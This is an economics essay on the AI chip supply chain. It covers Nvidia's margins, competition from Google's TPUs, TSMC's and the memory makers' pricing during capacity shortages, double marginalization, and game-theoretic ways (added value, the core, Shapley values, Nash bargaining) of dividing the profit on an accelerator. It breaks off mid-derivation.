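But Bernstein's price for the TPU looks too high. A 55% margin on $22,000 leaves a manufacturing cost of $9,900 before memory, while Epoch AI estimates $4,600 to $5,500 with memory. The complete system works out at about $42,000 per TPU, well above the $25,000 that Anthropic apparently agreed to pay. At Anthropic's price, a gigawatt of TPUs would cost about $28 billion, 28% less than a gigawatt of Rubin. Bernstein warns that Google and OpenAI publish less about their systems than Nvidia does and that its estimates for them could change a lot.

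### Why Nvidia's reported margin hardly moved

Competition has already helped some buyers without lowering Nvidia's gross margin. In November 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had saved about 30% on its Nvidia fleet before it had deployed any TPUs. They think Nvidia invests in AI developers rather than cutting prices, because price cuts would lower its gross margin and alarm its shareholders. The Decoder instead described the saving as a discount that OpenAI negotiated by threatening to switch.

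Suppose a developer buys $100 of chips that cost Nvidia $25, and Nvidia invests $30 in the developer in exchange for shares. Nvidia reports a gross margin of 75%, but any discount it has given depends on what the shares turn out to be worth. If they are worth $30, there is no discount. If they are worth $15, the effective price is $85 and the margin is about 71%. If they are worth nothing, the effective price is $70 and the margin is 64%, so the 30% saving is the most that Nvidia could have given up.

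An ordinary discount to one customer would be hard to see in Nvidia's accounts. If OpenAI accounted for a tenth of revenue and then got 30% off, Nvidia's gross margin would fall from 75% to 74.2%.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that in August 2026 Nvidia also promised credit support worth over $100 billion to an OpenAI data center in Ohio that will use only Nvidia's chips. If that support lowered the interest rate on $100 billion of debt by two percentage points, it would save OpenAI $2 billion a year, and that saving would not appear in Nvidia's gross margin. By October, OpenAI was nonetheless planning to buy Google's TPUs, and Oracle had announced that it would rent them out from 2027.

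Anthropic has gone further, with $161.2 billion of five-year leases for TPU systems through Broadcom. Parekh links about half of Anthropic's nearly $800 billion in computing commitments to Google's chips, but some of that half is a general Google Cloud contract with no stated share for TPUs. Most of this spending is still to come, so it could not have affected Nvidia's margin in 2026.

Nvidia's sales show a possible early effect of custom chips. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) gives data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the October quarter, up 110% in a year. Of this, $60.1 billion came from the largest cloud companies and $47.5 billion from everyone else, according to secwatch.observer. Sales to everyone else rose by 195%, which implies growth of only about 71% for the large cloud companies. Those companies are the customers most likely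 to have their own chips, so their slower growth is what one would expect if custom chips were taking some of Nvidia's potential sales, though smaller cloud companies and other businesses may simply have been catching up.

Competition can also keep a price from rising. Nishball, Patel and Cheang argued in *AI Value Capture* (May 2026) that Nvidia could charge about 40% more for Rubin servers and still leave customers with cheaper computing than before. At unchanged costs, a 40% increase would raise a 75% gross margin to 82%. They suggest that Nvidia held back because it feared antitrust action and did not want to drive customers toward other chips. Economists call it limit pricing when a dominant firm gives up some profit now to make entry less attractive to rivals.

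Nvidia may have done the same with the previous generation. *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) attributed Blackwell's modest price increase to custom chips, AMD and the many H100s already in use. If this is right, rivals were affecting Nvidia's prices before they had taken much business from it, and a steady margin of 75% is weak evidence that competition has had no effect.

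Networking prices show more directly what alternatives are worth to a buyer. Nvidia charges most customers similar prices for accelerators, but Nishball and colleagues found in a survey that a small cloud company could pay twice as much as a large one for the same Nvidia network switch. Small companies pay more because, unlike large ones, they often lack the engineers to build a network from other firms' equipment.

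### Software, power and supply

Most AI developers write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and moving to another chip means rewriting and retuning some of that code. The cost is roughly fixed, so it matters less to a larger buyer. Patel and colleagues calculate that training on rented TPUs at 19% of their theoretical speed would cost Anthropic the same as training on Nvidia's GB300 at 30%. They expect Anthropic to reach 40% on TPUs, which would cut the cost of a given amount of training by about 52%. Anthropic employs former Google engineers who know the TPU's software well. A company without such engineers could fall below 19% and lose money by switching.

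Google is trying to make it easier to switch to its TPUs. Its TorchTPU software lets programs written in PyTorch, the most common framework for AI models, treat a TPU as an ordinary device. In September 2026 the software was in private testing, with a public release planned for October. The first model still took hundreds of hours of engineering to run well.

Changing suppliers is also harder when a model is closely tied to particular hardware. The investor Gavin Baker, quoted by MBI Deep Dives, argues that many leading models now suit one type of system so well that they run less efficiently on any other. This would protect Google's sales to Anthropic as much as Nvidia's sales to other developers.

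Cloud companies buy many of their Nvidia chips to rent to others, which further limits their ability to switch to rival chips. Amazon can move its own work to Trainium, but it cannot make its customers do so. Nvidia's software therefore protects it more when many small customers choose the chips than when a few AI developers do.

Power efficiency may protect the margin more than software does. A data center's electricity supply limits how many chips it can run, so less efficient chips reduce what the whole building can earn. Huang has valued a gigawatt of computing at $40 billion a year, but *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) finds that contracts of five years or more pay about $10 billion to $20 billion a year. At those rates, if a rival's chips did 20% less work per watt, the owner of a gigawatt data center would lose $10 billion to $20 billion of revenue over five years. In Bernstein's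 model, all the Rubin accelerators in such a data center cost $14 billion without their memory, so the rival might have to give its chips away to compete.

Nvidia now sells Rubin largely on this basis, claiming about ten times as many tokens per megawatt as its Grace Blackwell racks (Hsiao, 2026, *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72*). The gain in raw calculating speed is smaller. Bernstein puts Rubin at 3.5 times the speed per rack (华尔街见闻, 2026, *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*), and a Rubin rack also uses more power.

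These figures allow a rough comparison between Nvidia's Rubin and Google's TPU v7. A gigawatt powers about 256,000 Rubin accelerators or 626,000 TPUs. If a Rubin accelerator is 3.5 times as fast as a GB200 and a TPU is 0.9 times as fast, a Rubin data center has about 59% more computing power than a TPU data center at almost the same cost. If customers use 40% of a TPU's theoretical speed but only 30% of Rubin's, the advantage shrinks to about 19%. Google's current chip competes well with Blackwell, but Google will probably need its eighth-generation TPU to put the same pressure on Rubin's price.

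Wafers and memory are scarce, and Nvidia has reserved much of the supply. As long as that lasts, a rival with a better design can sell only as many chips as it can get wafers and memory for.

### What buyers would save

A lower designer's margin cuts the cost of the chips, but not of the building, the power equipment or the other suppliers' parts. If Nvidia's products account for a share *s* of the cost of a data center, and its gross margin falls from *m* to *m*′, the total falls by

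*s*(*m* − *m*′) / (1 − *m*′).

In late 2025, a one-gigawatt data center cost roughly $50 billion, of which about $22 billion went to Nvidia. At a 75% gross margin, Nvidia's direct costs were $5.5 billion. The table shows what the data center would cost at lower margins.

| Nvidia's gross margin | Paid to Nvidia | Cost of the data center | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | $22.0 billion | $50.0 billion | |
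| 65% | $15.7 billion | $43.7 billion | 13% |
| 50% | $11.0 billion | $39.0 billion | 22% |
| 40% | $9.2 billion | $37.2 billion | 26% |
| 20% | $6.9 billion | $34.9 billion | 30% |
| 0% | $5.5 billion | $33.5 billion | 33% |

Lowering the margin from 75% to 50% saves $11 billion, twice as much as lowering it from 50% to zero, so moderate competition would give buyers most of the possible savings. Even if chips were sold at manufacturing cost, two-thirds of the bill would remain.

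In Bernstein's October 2026 model, a gigawatt of Rubin costs $39.5 billion, including $16.6 billion (42%) for the accelerators and their HBM. Halving the price of the accelerators and HBM would save 21% of the total, almost the same as in the late-2025 figures. Nvidia also supplies CPUs, networking and other parts of the rack. If it earned the same margin on everything in the racks, which cost $26.8 billion, the saving would be 34%. Other companies supply some of that equipment, so the true saving is between 21% and 34%.

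Yearly costs would fall by a similar percentage. Epoch AI converts purchase prices into annual costs, including a return on capital, by multiplying them by 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for buildings. If $34 billion of the $50 billion goes on computing equipment and electricity costs $1.3 billion a year, as Bernstein assumes, the data center costs about $11.5 billion a year. An $11 billion cut in the price of Nvidia's products would then save $2.6 billion a year, or 23%.

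The foundry's prices matter far less to the buyer than Nvidia's. Bernstein has estimated that foundries receive about $1.1 billion for the accelerators in a gigawatt of GB200 systems, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, an Investing.com article. If wafers were free and Nvidia passed on the whole saving, the buyer would save a tenth as much as if Nvidia halved its prices.

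Cheaper chips would not necessarily make computing cheaper to rent. Nishball and colleagues estimate that, at Nvidia's planned prices, a cloud company must charge about $4.92 per hour for each Rubin accelerator to earn its usual return. Its customers could pay up to $12.25 per hour before an older Nvidia chip became the better deal. As long as accelerators are scarce, a cut in Nvidia's margin would mostly raise the profits of the cloud companies that own them.

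## Who keeps the profit when manufacturing capacity is scarce

While factories are running at full capacity, a new chip designer may not lower the price of accelerators, but it can change who earns the profit.

### A fixed number of chips

Suppose the demand for accelerators is

*P* = 50,000 − 5,000*Q*,

where *P* is the price in dollars and *Q* is the number of chips sold in a year, in millions. Each chip costs its designer $6,400 to manufacture, as a B200 does, and the fabricators have capacity for 3 million. Buyers will take all 3 million at a price of $35,000.

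A single designer would use the whole capacity. To sell one more chip, it has to lower the price of all the others slightly, so the extra revenue is 50,000 − 10,000*Q* rather than the full price. At 3 million chips that is still $20,000, well above the $6,400 cost, so the designer would make more if it could. Ten designers with equally good chips would face the same capacity limit, so together they would also sell 3 million at $35,000.

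Chip buyers pay the same whether there is one designer or ten, but the number of designers affects who gets the $28,600 above manufacturing cost. A single designer has no rivals bidding for parts. With ten, each gains by slightly outbidding the others for another wafer or memory stack, until a chip earns just enough to pay for its research. If research costs $2,000 to $3,000 per chip, about $26,000 of the $28,600 goes to whoever owns the scarce capacity.

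With more capacity, the number of designers starts to matter to buyers:

| Capacity | Price with one designer | Price with many designers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 million chips | $35,000 | $35,000 |
| 4.36 million | $28,200 | $28,200 |
| 6 million | $28,200 | $20,000 |
| 8.72 million | $28,200 | $6,400 |

A single designer would stop at 4.36 million chips, because beyond that point an extra chip brings in less than $6,400, and would leave the rest of the 6 million capacity idle. Competing designers would fill the factories, and the price would fall to $20,000. In Cournot's model, three designers would be enough to do this, since they would want to make 6.5 million chips, while two would make 5.8 million.

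The result for 3 million chips depends on how strongly buyers react to price. The demand curve *P* = 95,000 − 20,000*Q* also gives a price of $35,000 at 3 million chips, but on that curve a single designer would make only 2.2 million and charge about $50,700. A second designer would then help buyers even with capacity fixed. Demand might be that unresponsive in the short run, but Nvidia's growing supply commitments suggest that the company isn't holding back output.

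### The bottleneck moves

An accelerator needs dies, memory and packaging in fixed proportions, so only suppliers of the scarcest input can charge extra because of a shortage. If there is enough packaging for 3 million chips and enough memory for 4 million, a quarter of the memory has no use in accelerators, and memory makers competing for orders can't charge extra for it. If a different input becomes the scarcest, the extra profit should shift to its suppliers.

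According to Epoch AI, packaging was the first bottleneck. In late 2024 and early 2025, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. Their share fell to 80–85% after TSMC expanded, and HBM became the bottleneck during 2025. US export controls had just reduced demand for HBM by shutting out Chinese customers, to whom Samsung alone had shipped about $1.4 billion of it in December 2024. But the four American designers were moving to chips with much more memory, and by the second half of 2025 they were using almost the entire world supply.

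Processor wafers were easier to get because accelerators used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge capacity in 2024 and 2025. A designer that needed more could outbid a maker of phone or PC chips. Epoch AI expected wafers to become harder to get as Rubin and other new accelerators moved to TSMC's 3 nm process, and by May 2026 they apparently had. Nishball and colleagues called 3 nm capacity arguably the tightest constraint, and expected TSMC to run its 3 nm lines above their rated capacity in the second half of the year.

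Packaging then became a constraint again. In July, in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said capacity was so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth. He welcomed Intel's competing EMIB technology, since every module Intel packages still needs a wafer, and TSMC earns most of its money from wafers.

By mid-2026, all three inputs were scarce at once. The simple theory doesn't determine how the profit is divided in that case, because the owner of any one input could hold up production of the chip.

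The memory makers' prices and margins moved roughly as the theory predicts, though with a delay. HBM was already the bottleneck in 2025, when Epoch AI still put its price at $14 to $17 per GB, but its price rose steeply only later. The theory fits TSMC much less well. Nishball and colleagues estimated in May 2026 that memory prices had risen sixfold in a year, while TSMC and Nvidia had barely changed their prices.

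The profit that those two companies passed up went to others. The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose 40% from its low in October 2025, and Anthropic's gross margin on running its models rose from 38% to over 70%. When a firm sells something scarce for less than buyers would pay, its customers gain the difference, which they may keep or pass on to their own customers.

### How much TSMC has raised prices

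At TSMC's annual meeting in June 2026, a few weeks after that estimate, Wei ruled out price increases like the memory makers'. "Although I do envy their 80% gross margins, we won't do that," he said, according to KrASIA's *TSMC “not afraid of competition” as CEO wishes Elon Musk good luck*. He said that customers' trust mattered more. But he told reporters after the meeting that TSMC does want to raise prices and is working on it, according to Central News Agency's *TSMC's Wei* (2026).

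Press reports of increases have been appearing ever since:

- TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15% in second half* (2026) gives a figure of up to 15% for 3 nm wafers in late 2026.
- The Standard's *TSMC to raise chipmaking prices by up to 10 percent in 2027*, citing Nikkei Asia, puts the basic increase for 2027 at 5% to 10%, to cover the cost of materials, equipment and overseas plants.
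- TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Plans Up to 10% Price Hikes in 2027* (2026) adds a surcharge of 10% to 15% on high-performance computing orders above the volume a customer originally committed to.
- 金融界's *再涨价！消息称台积电先进晶圆价格2027Q1拟计划再上调6%~8%* (2026) repeats a Korean report of another 6% to 8% on the most advanced wafers in early 2027, after a rise of 10% to 20%.

Some of these probably describe the same increase. TSMC doesn't comment on its prices, though a spokesperson told Reuters that its pricing is "strategic, not opportunistic."

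Even the largest of these reported increases would add little to the cost of an accelerator. A 15% rise in 2026, followed by 10% plus a 15% surcharge in 2027, would take the price of a 3 nm wafer from $20,000 to about $28,800. That would add roughly $500 to the cost of a Rubin module, or less than 1% of its $55,000 price. An increase in the HBM4 price from $17 per GB to the $30.60 that Bernstein now assumes would add more than $4,000.

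Much of the basic increase may only cover higher costs. TSMC said in October that its new overseas plants would lower its 2026 gross margin by nearly two percentage points, rising to three or four points over the next several years. At a gross margin of 66%, TSMC would have to raise prices by about 3% to 6% to recover one or two points, which is more than half of the reported 5% to 10% increase.

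Some evidence weighs against the idea that TSMC has held back on price. Zafar, in *TSMC Follows Samsung and SK Hynix Into Price Surge*, relays a report from Culpium that TSMC surprised its customers by raising prices on processes as old as 7 nm in response to the memory makers' increases. TSMC's gross margin has also climbed from above 40% to above 60%, as Wei pointed out. So TSMC has been raising prices for years, but much more slowly than it could have.

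At a die yield of 60% and a packaging yield of 90%, a 3 nm wafer is enough for about 17 Rubin modules. Nvidia earns a gross profit of roughly $800,000 on those modules, while TSMC charges about $20,000 for the wafer.

### Why TSMC holds back

Nvidia could survive a sudden fivefold increase in the wafer price, despite Wei's own explanation that customers could not survive a four- or fivefold increase. It would add about $4,400 to the cost of a B200 and lower the chip's gross margin from 82% to 69%.

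Smaller customers could not absorb wafer prices five times as high as today's. TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) reports that Taiwanese chip designers would lose four to five points of gross margin if they had to absorb the foundry increases planned for 2027. If those increases average 20%, wafers cost these companies 20% to 25% of their revenue, and paying five times the current price would add costs equal to 80% to 100% of revenue. But TSMC could charge accelerator designers more than other customers, and the surcharge on high-performance computing is a step in that direction.

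Trust better explains the difference between TSMC and the memory makers. Wei told analysts in July that choosing a foundry isn't like buying milk at 7-Eleven, a comparison he borrowed from a customer. It takes about five years to learn a new process, run test chips, prepare capacity and reach high volume. A designer has to spend most of the money for this work before it knows what its wafers will cost. The foundry could then raise the price, and the designer would have no alternative. Economists call this the hold-up problem. A foundry that did this once would have trouble persuading anyone to design for its next process.

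Memory buyers are less exposed because they can divide their orders among three suppliers that make similar products. The memory makers therefore have less of this kind of trust to lose. They also sell to phone and PC makers, who bid for much of the same production capacity, so a general memory shortage raises the price of memory for accelerators too.

Nishball and colleagues think TSMC's restraint on wafer prices is a strategic mistake, and that Nvidia would welcome higher prices because rivals with thinner margins could not afford them. They cite Huang's 2024 statement that TSMC should charge more. They also describe TSMC's policy as giving up some profit in good years to protect profit in bad ones. SK hynix's loss in 2023 is a fair argument for such a policy.

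Fear of rivals probably plays a smaller part. According to 金融界, some customers, including Qualcomm and AMD, are under pressure to look for another supplier, partly because of price but also because they can't get enough wafers. Holding prices down doesn't relieve the shortage, and may make it worse by encouraging customers to order more. If TSMC mainly wanted to keep customers away from Samsung and Intel, it would have done better to build more factories sooner. Li (2026) points out in *TSMC raises 2027 chip prices, giving Intel fresh pricing room* that TSMC's price increases may also let Intel charge more.

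Political exposure is a plausible reason for TSMC's caution about raising prices, but it is hard to test. TSMC makes nearly all of the world's leading accelerators, and a sudden price increase would fall mostly on American companies. In July it also added $100 billion to its planned investment in Arizona, for a total of $265 billion. Nishball and colleagues believe TSMC is cautious partly to avoid regulators' attention, but they infer this from its behavior and don't point to any government that has threatened action over wafer prices.

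Fear of building too much explains the shortage better than it explains the low price. A company worried about idle factories could still charge more for wafers now and use the money as protection. An artificially low price also makes planning harder, because it gives customers a reason to exaggerate their needs. Wei said he believes each customer is telling the truth, but "all the truth together is not a truth." TSMC now checks for itself how far along its customers' data centers are.

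TSMC seems to be changing its payment terms faster than its prices. TechSpot cites a Chinese report that the company now sets a credit limit for each customer and wants cash for any part of an order above that limit. Nishball and colleagues predicted in May that TSMC was more likely to seek prepayments than to raise prices by a large amount. A prepayment moves some of the risk of idle factories to the customer without changing the price of a wafer.

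### What could end the shortage

TSMC's investment was roughly flat for several years after 2021, and fell in both 2023 and 2024, just as cloud companies were starting to spend heavily on AI. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* blames this weak investment for the present shortage. Factories take a long time to build, so most of the money TSMC spent in 2026 will produce chips only in 2028 and 2029. By investing cautiously, TSMC avoids the risk of idle factories, but its customers risk losing revenue because they can't get enough chips.

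The fixed-capacity example helps explain the caution. Suppose competition among designers lets a single foundry collect the full difference between each chip's price and $6,400. It would collect $85.8 billion a year with capacity for 3 million chips and $94.4 billion with capacity for 4 million, but only $81.6 billion with capacity for 6 million, before subtracting the cost of the extra factories. A sole owner of capacity would therefore build much less than buyers want.

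Stratechery argues that only competition from Samsung or Intel would make TSMC invest more. In the example this depends on timing:

| Situation | What TSMC gains by adding capacity for 1 million chips |
|---|---|
| No rival foundry | $8.6 billion |
| A rival will add the same amount unless TSMC does it first | $23.6 billion |
| A rival has already added the same amount | $3.6 billion |

Expansion becomes far more attractive when a rival threatens to build, but less attractive once the rival has built. Buyers gain either way because total capacity rises. TSMC's recent plans look like a response to the threat. Wei told investors in October that the company had no intention of leaving business to others, according to the transcript published by 华尔街见闻.

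TSMC has announced dates for several new 3 nm plants:

| Plant | Start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second plant | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, additional plant | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second plant | 2028 |

This is unusual, because TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a process once capacity reaches the original target. TSMC is also converting 5 nm equipment to make 3 nm chips, and expects its 2 nm capacity to more than double in 2027.

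New capacity lowers prices only if it grows faster than demand. If buyers wanted twice as many chips at every price, the demand curve in the example would become *P* = 50,000 − 2,500*Q*, and 6 million chips would sell for $35,000 each, the same price as 3 million do now. In January 2026 TSMC expected its revenue from AI accelerators to grow by 55% to 60% a year over five years, and by July Wei said the outlook was stronger than that. At 55% a year, revenue doubles in about 19 months. As an analyst on the July call remembered it, TSMC had planned to expand its 3 nm and 5 nm capacity by about 25% a year, which would double it in about three years, but Wei said the plans were now bigger.

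#### Samsung, Intel and Terafab

Samsung is the nearest alternative to TSMC for processor dies, and its memory profits give it plenty of money to invest. It is aiming for a yield above 70% on the second version of its 2 nm process. Customers are unlikely to move large orders until it reaches that yield, and even then a new design would take years to reach volume. Intel has strong support from the US government and, according to KrASIA, is still one of TSMC's ten largest customers. Its packaging could ease the shortage sooner than its wafer production could.

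All these companies need lithography machines from ASML, which says it won't be able to meet demand through 2028, according to TechSpot. Higher spending alone won't end the shortage quickly, because until then a machine that goes to Samsung may be one that TSMC doesn't get.

Elon Musk's Terafab, the most ambitious plan, aims to produce a million wafers a month, about six times the 160,000 to 175,000 that TSMC's 3 nm lines were producing in the second quarter of 2026. In June Wei wished Musk good luck and said it would take a long time. By October TSMC was in talks about using some of Terafab's capacity and had sent a team to Texas to look at possible sites of its own. Wei said that different kinds of partnership were possible, but that TSMC would have to operate any factory involved. On those terms, Terafab would increase the supply of chips without creating a new competitor to TSMC, which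 would keep its control over how many wafers reach the market.

#### Memory plants and long contracts

Customers have probably done more to fund new capacity in memory than elsewhere. Epoch AI reports that they have offered to finance new production lines for SK hynix and to buy lithography machines for it. Long-term agreements also help memory makers expand with less fear of another collapse like the one in 2023. Hsiao (2026) suggests in *SK Hynix's record quarter* that the industry's usual cycle of boom and bust is giving way to steadier conditions, at least for now.

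Contracts also affect who keeps the scarcity profit. Suppose one designer has a contract for the parts for 2 million chips at $6,400 each, and ten rivals bid for the parts for the remaining million, pushing their price up to nearly $35,000 per chip. The designer with the contract pays $6,400 and keeps the full $28,600 per chip. This is roughly Nvidia's position if its supply commitments fix prices as well as quantities. If the shortage ends early, the contract could leave it paying more than its competitors.

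SK hynix's forecast that the shortage will last through 2030 deserves some skepticism, since a customer who believes it is more likely to sign a long contract at today's prices. In June, Wei was more optimistic about components in general, and memory especially, saying that buyers and suppliers would find a balance and that "it won't be painful for three consecutive years." He sounded more like SK hynix in July when discussing TSMC's own market, where he expected strong demand until 2029 or 2030, though he wasn't sure whether there would be a dip along the way.

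### Two markups on one chip

After a capacity shortage ends, double marginalization can still keep prices high. This happens when a fabricator with market power adds a markup to its parts, and the designer treats that markup as a cost and adds its own on top. Each firm restricts output without accounting for the profit the other loses as a result.

This example uses the same demand curve and the B200's resource cost of $2,880, and assumes there is enough capacity for everyone. Each supplier sets its price first, and the designer then decides how many chips to make.

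| Arrangement | Price | Chips sold | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm designs and manufactures | $26,400 | 4.71 million | $111 billion |
| One designer and one fabricator | $38,200 | 2.36 million | $83 billion |
| One designer, one foundry and one memory maker | $42,100 | 1.57 million | $62 billion |

A merger between the designer and a single fabricator would be one of the few between powerful companies that help their customers. It would cut the price by almost a third and double the number of chips, and the firms would still earn more in total.

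The benefit of a merger would be much smaller in today's chain, because Nvidia pays the fabricators about $6,400 per chip, far less than the $26,400 that a single fabricator would charge in the second row. At that cost, a single designer would charge $28,200, and a merger would lower the price by only 6%. The saving grows as memory becomes more expensive. If the designer paid $14,000 for manufacturing and the resource cost stayed the same, it would charge $32,000, and a merger would lower the price by 17%.

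A merger would not lower the price while the factories are full. With capacity for 3 million chips, a combined firm would sell all 3 million at $35,000 each, and so would a separate designer paying $6,400 per chip.

Firms can also avoid the second markup without merging. A fabricator can sell wafers at close to cost and take its profit as a fixed fee, which doesn't affect the designer's decision about whether to order one more chip. A nonrefundable capacity fee paid in advance would work this way, but an ordinary prepayment would not, because it counts toward the price of each wafer. TSMC's reported surcharge on extra orders has the opposite effect because it raises the cost of each additional chip. The surcharge does little harm during a shortage, but it would reduce output if TSMC kept it after supply recovered.

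Competition among designers removes one of the markups too. If many designers with equal chips bought from a single fabricator with plenty of capacity, the price would be $26,400 before research costs, the same as with a merger, and nearly all the profit would go to the fabricator. The price would fall below that only if fabricators competed as well.

A merger could also harm rival chip designers. TSMC makes chips for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, so if Nvidia owned it, Nvidia could charge the others more or refuse to supply them. The table doesn't show this effect because it includes only one designer. Buyers would benefit from a merger only if the factories had spare capacity and rival designers could still get wafers on reasonable terms.

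## Can each firm's contribution be measured?

In 2025 Nvidia received about 89% of the joint surplus on a B200, the memory makers 6% and TSMC 4%. Whether that split is reasonable seems to depend on how much each of them contributed. A B200 cannot be sold without a design, processor dies and memory, so the loss of any one of them would eliminate the whole surplus of about $32,000. Nvidia, TSMC and the memory makers can therefore each claim all of it, and their claims add up to 300%.

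The 19th-century economist John Stuart Mill thought such questions had no answer. In *The Principles of Political Economy*, he responded to writers who believed that nature contributed more to farming than to manufacturing and who cited the rent of land as proof. Mill replied that when labor and nature are both indispensable, asking which contributes more is like asking which half of a pair of scissors does more of the cutting. Land earns rent because its supply is limited, and air would too if it were scarce and could be owned. On this view, a high payment is evidence of scarcity rather than of a larger contribution.

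People divide credit anyway, often by treating one of the parties as background. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) describes a charity that sends vaccination reminders in India using infrastructure that the government provides. The charity seems to deserve all the credit if the infrastructure is already there, but the government seems to deserve it if the charity is ready and the infrastructure comes later. Similarly, someone who takes TSMC's factories for granted will credit the surplus to Nvidia's design, and someone who takes the design for granted will credit it to the factories.

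Game theorists have several ways to measure a firm's contribution without choosing which other firms to take as given. All of them start from what each possible group of firms could earn without the others.

### Added value

Suppose there is a designer N, a rival designer R and a foundry T. N and T together create a surplus of 100, and R and T create 60. T has room for only one designer's chips, so all three firms together still create 100. No other group creates a surplus, because producing chips to sell takes both a designer and a foundry.

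A firm's added value is the total that everyone creates together, minus the total that the others could create without it. Brandenburger and Stuart (1996), in *Value-based Business Strategy*, gave the idea an exact definition for a firm, its suppliers and its buyers. Writing *v* for what a group can create, the added values are:

- N: *v*(N, T, R) − *v*(T, R) = 100 − 60 = 40
- T: *v*(N, T, R) − *v*(N, R) = 100 − 0 = 100
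- R: *v*(N, T, R) − *v*(N, T) = 100 − 100 = 0

These add up to 140, but there is only 100 to share, so the firms cannot all receive their added value. Added value works better as an upper limit on what each firm can receive. If N received 45, T and R would share 55, but they could create 60 without N. N therefore cannot keep more than 40 as long as any group of firms is free to make its own deal.

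Added value belongs to a particular firm, not to the type of product it makes. Adam Brandenburger and Barry Nalebuff illustrate this with laptop screens in *The Added-Value Theory of Business*, published in strategy+business. Without strong, light glass there would be no laptops, so glass in general is worth as much as the whole laptop. But several companies make it, and a laptop maker could replace any one of them for pennies.

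The same reasoning applies to memory, though the result depends heavily on whether the other makers have spare capacity. Suppose three memory makers can each supply enough for a million accelerators a year. With the demand curve used earlier, 3 million chips sell for $35,000 each, and at a resource cost of $2,880 per chip the surplus is $96.4 billion. If one memory maker disappears and the others are already at full capacity, 2 million chips sell for $40,000 each and the surplus falls to $74.2 billion, so the missing firm's added value is $22.1 billion. If the other two had enough idle production lines to fill the gap, its added value would be zero, even though its own output was the same.

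### Divisions that no group would walk away from

The core is the set of divisions of profit that no group of firms could improve on by leaving and dealing only among themselves. A division is in the core if the payments add up to the total and every group receives at least what it could create alone. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, traces the idea to Francis Ysidro Edgeworth, who called such divisions "final settlements" in 1881, and the game-theoretic definition to Donald Gillies in 1959.

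In the example, N and T can create 100 without R, so together they must receive all 100, and R gets nothing. T and R can create 60 without N, so T must receive at least 60. The core therefore gives T anything from 60 to 100 and N whatever is left. An even split between N and T is outside the core, because R could offer T 55 and keep 5, leaving both better off.

R earns nothing but has a large effect on how the profit is divided. Without R, T could end up with anything from 0 to 100, and R's presence raises that minimum to 60. T would therefore gain from keeping R in business, even if that meant giving up some profit on R's orders.

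The core need not contain exactly one division, and in some cases it contains none. In Serrano's example, three players vote and any two can win the whole prize. Whatever two of them agree on, the third can offer one of them more to switch.

Nvidia's share of the surplus looks too large for the core. For the division to be in the core, the fabricators, who received 11%, must have been unable to create more than that with anyone else. Bernstein puts the price before memory at $35,000 for AMD's accelerator and $55,000 for Nvidia's Rubin. If AMD could have used the same capacity to sell as many chips as Nvidia at $35,000 each, the fabricators could have insisted on roughly 60%. AMD could not have sold nearly that many, since most customers' software runs on Nvidia's chips, and it would have had to cut its price to try. But these limits seem very unlikely to reduce what the fabricators could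 have created with AMD to 11% of the surplus. TSMC's restraint on wafer prices probably explains part of Nvidia's large share, along with contracts the firms signed before the shortage became severe.

### Averaging over every order

The economist and mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a measure in 1953 that always gives exactly one division. Imagine that the firms arrive one at a time in a random order, and that each receives the amount by which its arrival raises the total. The Shapley value is a firm's average over all the possible orders. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, writes it as an expected value:

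φ*ᵢ* = E[*v*(*P* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*P*)],

where *P* is the group that arrived before firm *i*. Three firms can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | N receives | T receives | R receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, T, R | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| N, R, T | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| R, N, T | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| R, T, N | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| T, N, R | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| T, R, N | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| Average | 30 | 60 | 10 |

Unlike added values, these averages always sum to the total. Averaging also deals with Sempere's problem, because each party is already present in some orders and arrives last in others.

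The random arrivals are only a way to calculate the division. Shapley's argument for it was that it is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- The payments add up to the total.
- Firms that add the same amount to every group receive the same payment.
- A firm that adds nothing to any group receives nothing.
- If the firms share two separate projects, each firm's payment for both is the sum of its payments for each.

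The condition about separate projects has the least to do with fairness. Serrano describes it as a mathematical convenience, but the result does not depend on it. In 1985 Peyton Young replaced the last two conditions with the requirement that a firm's payment depend only on what it adds to each group, and he arrived at the same rule.

Giving R 10 puts this division outside the core, because N and T together receive only 90 and could have the full 100 without R. Serrano treats the core as a prediction of what firms will agree to, and the Shapley value as a recommendation for what they should receive. He credits Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell with a kind of negotiation that leads to the Shapley value. A randomly chosen player proposes a division, which takes effect only if everyone else accepts it. If anyone refuses, the proposer may have to leave with nothing, and the others lose whatever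 it would have added. On average, each player then receives its Shapley value.

R gets something in that procedure because its consent matters. But TSMC does not need AMD's consent to make chips for Nvidia, so the 10 for R is wrong as a prediction. It is easier to defend as a recommendation, because R's ability to take N's place protects T from a worse deal.

### Bargaining between two firms

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two people should expect from a deal that neither can make alone. He assumed that they are rational, know each other's preferences and are equally skilled at bargaining. He then set conditions for a solution:

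- No other possible deal is better for both of them.
- If their positions are identical, they gain the same amount.
- Removing a deal that they would not have chosen makes no difference.

Nash proved that only one outcome fits these conditions, the one that maximizes the product of the two people's gains. Each person's gain is measured from their fallback, which is what they would have if the talks failed. The outcome does not depend on the units used to measure each person's satisfaction.

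Suppose N has no fallback and T could earn 60 by working with R. If T receives *x*, the product is

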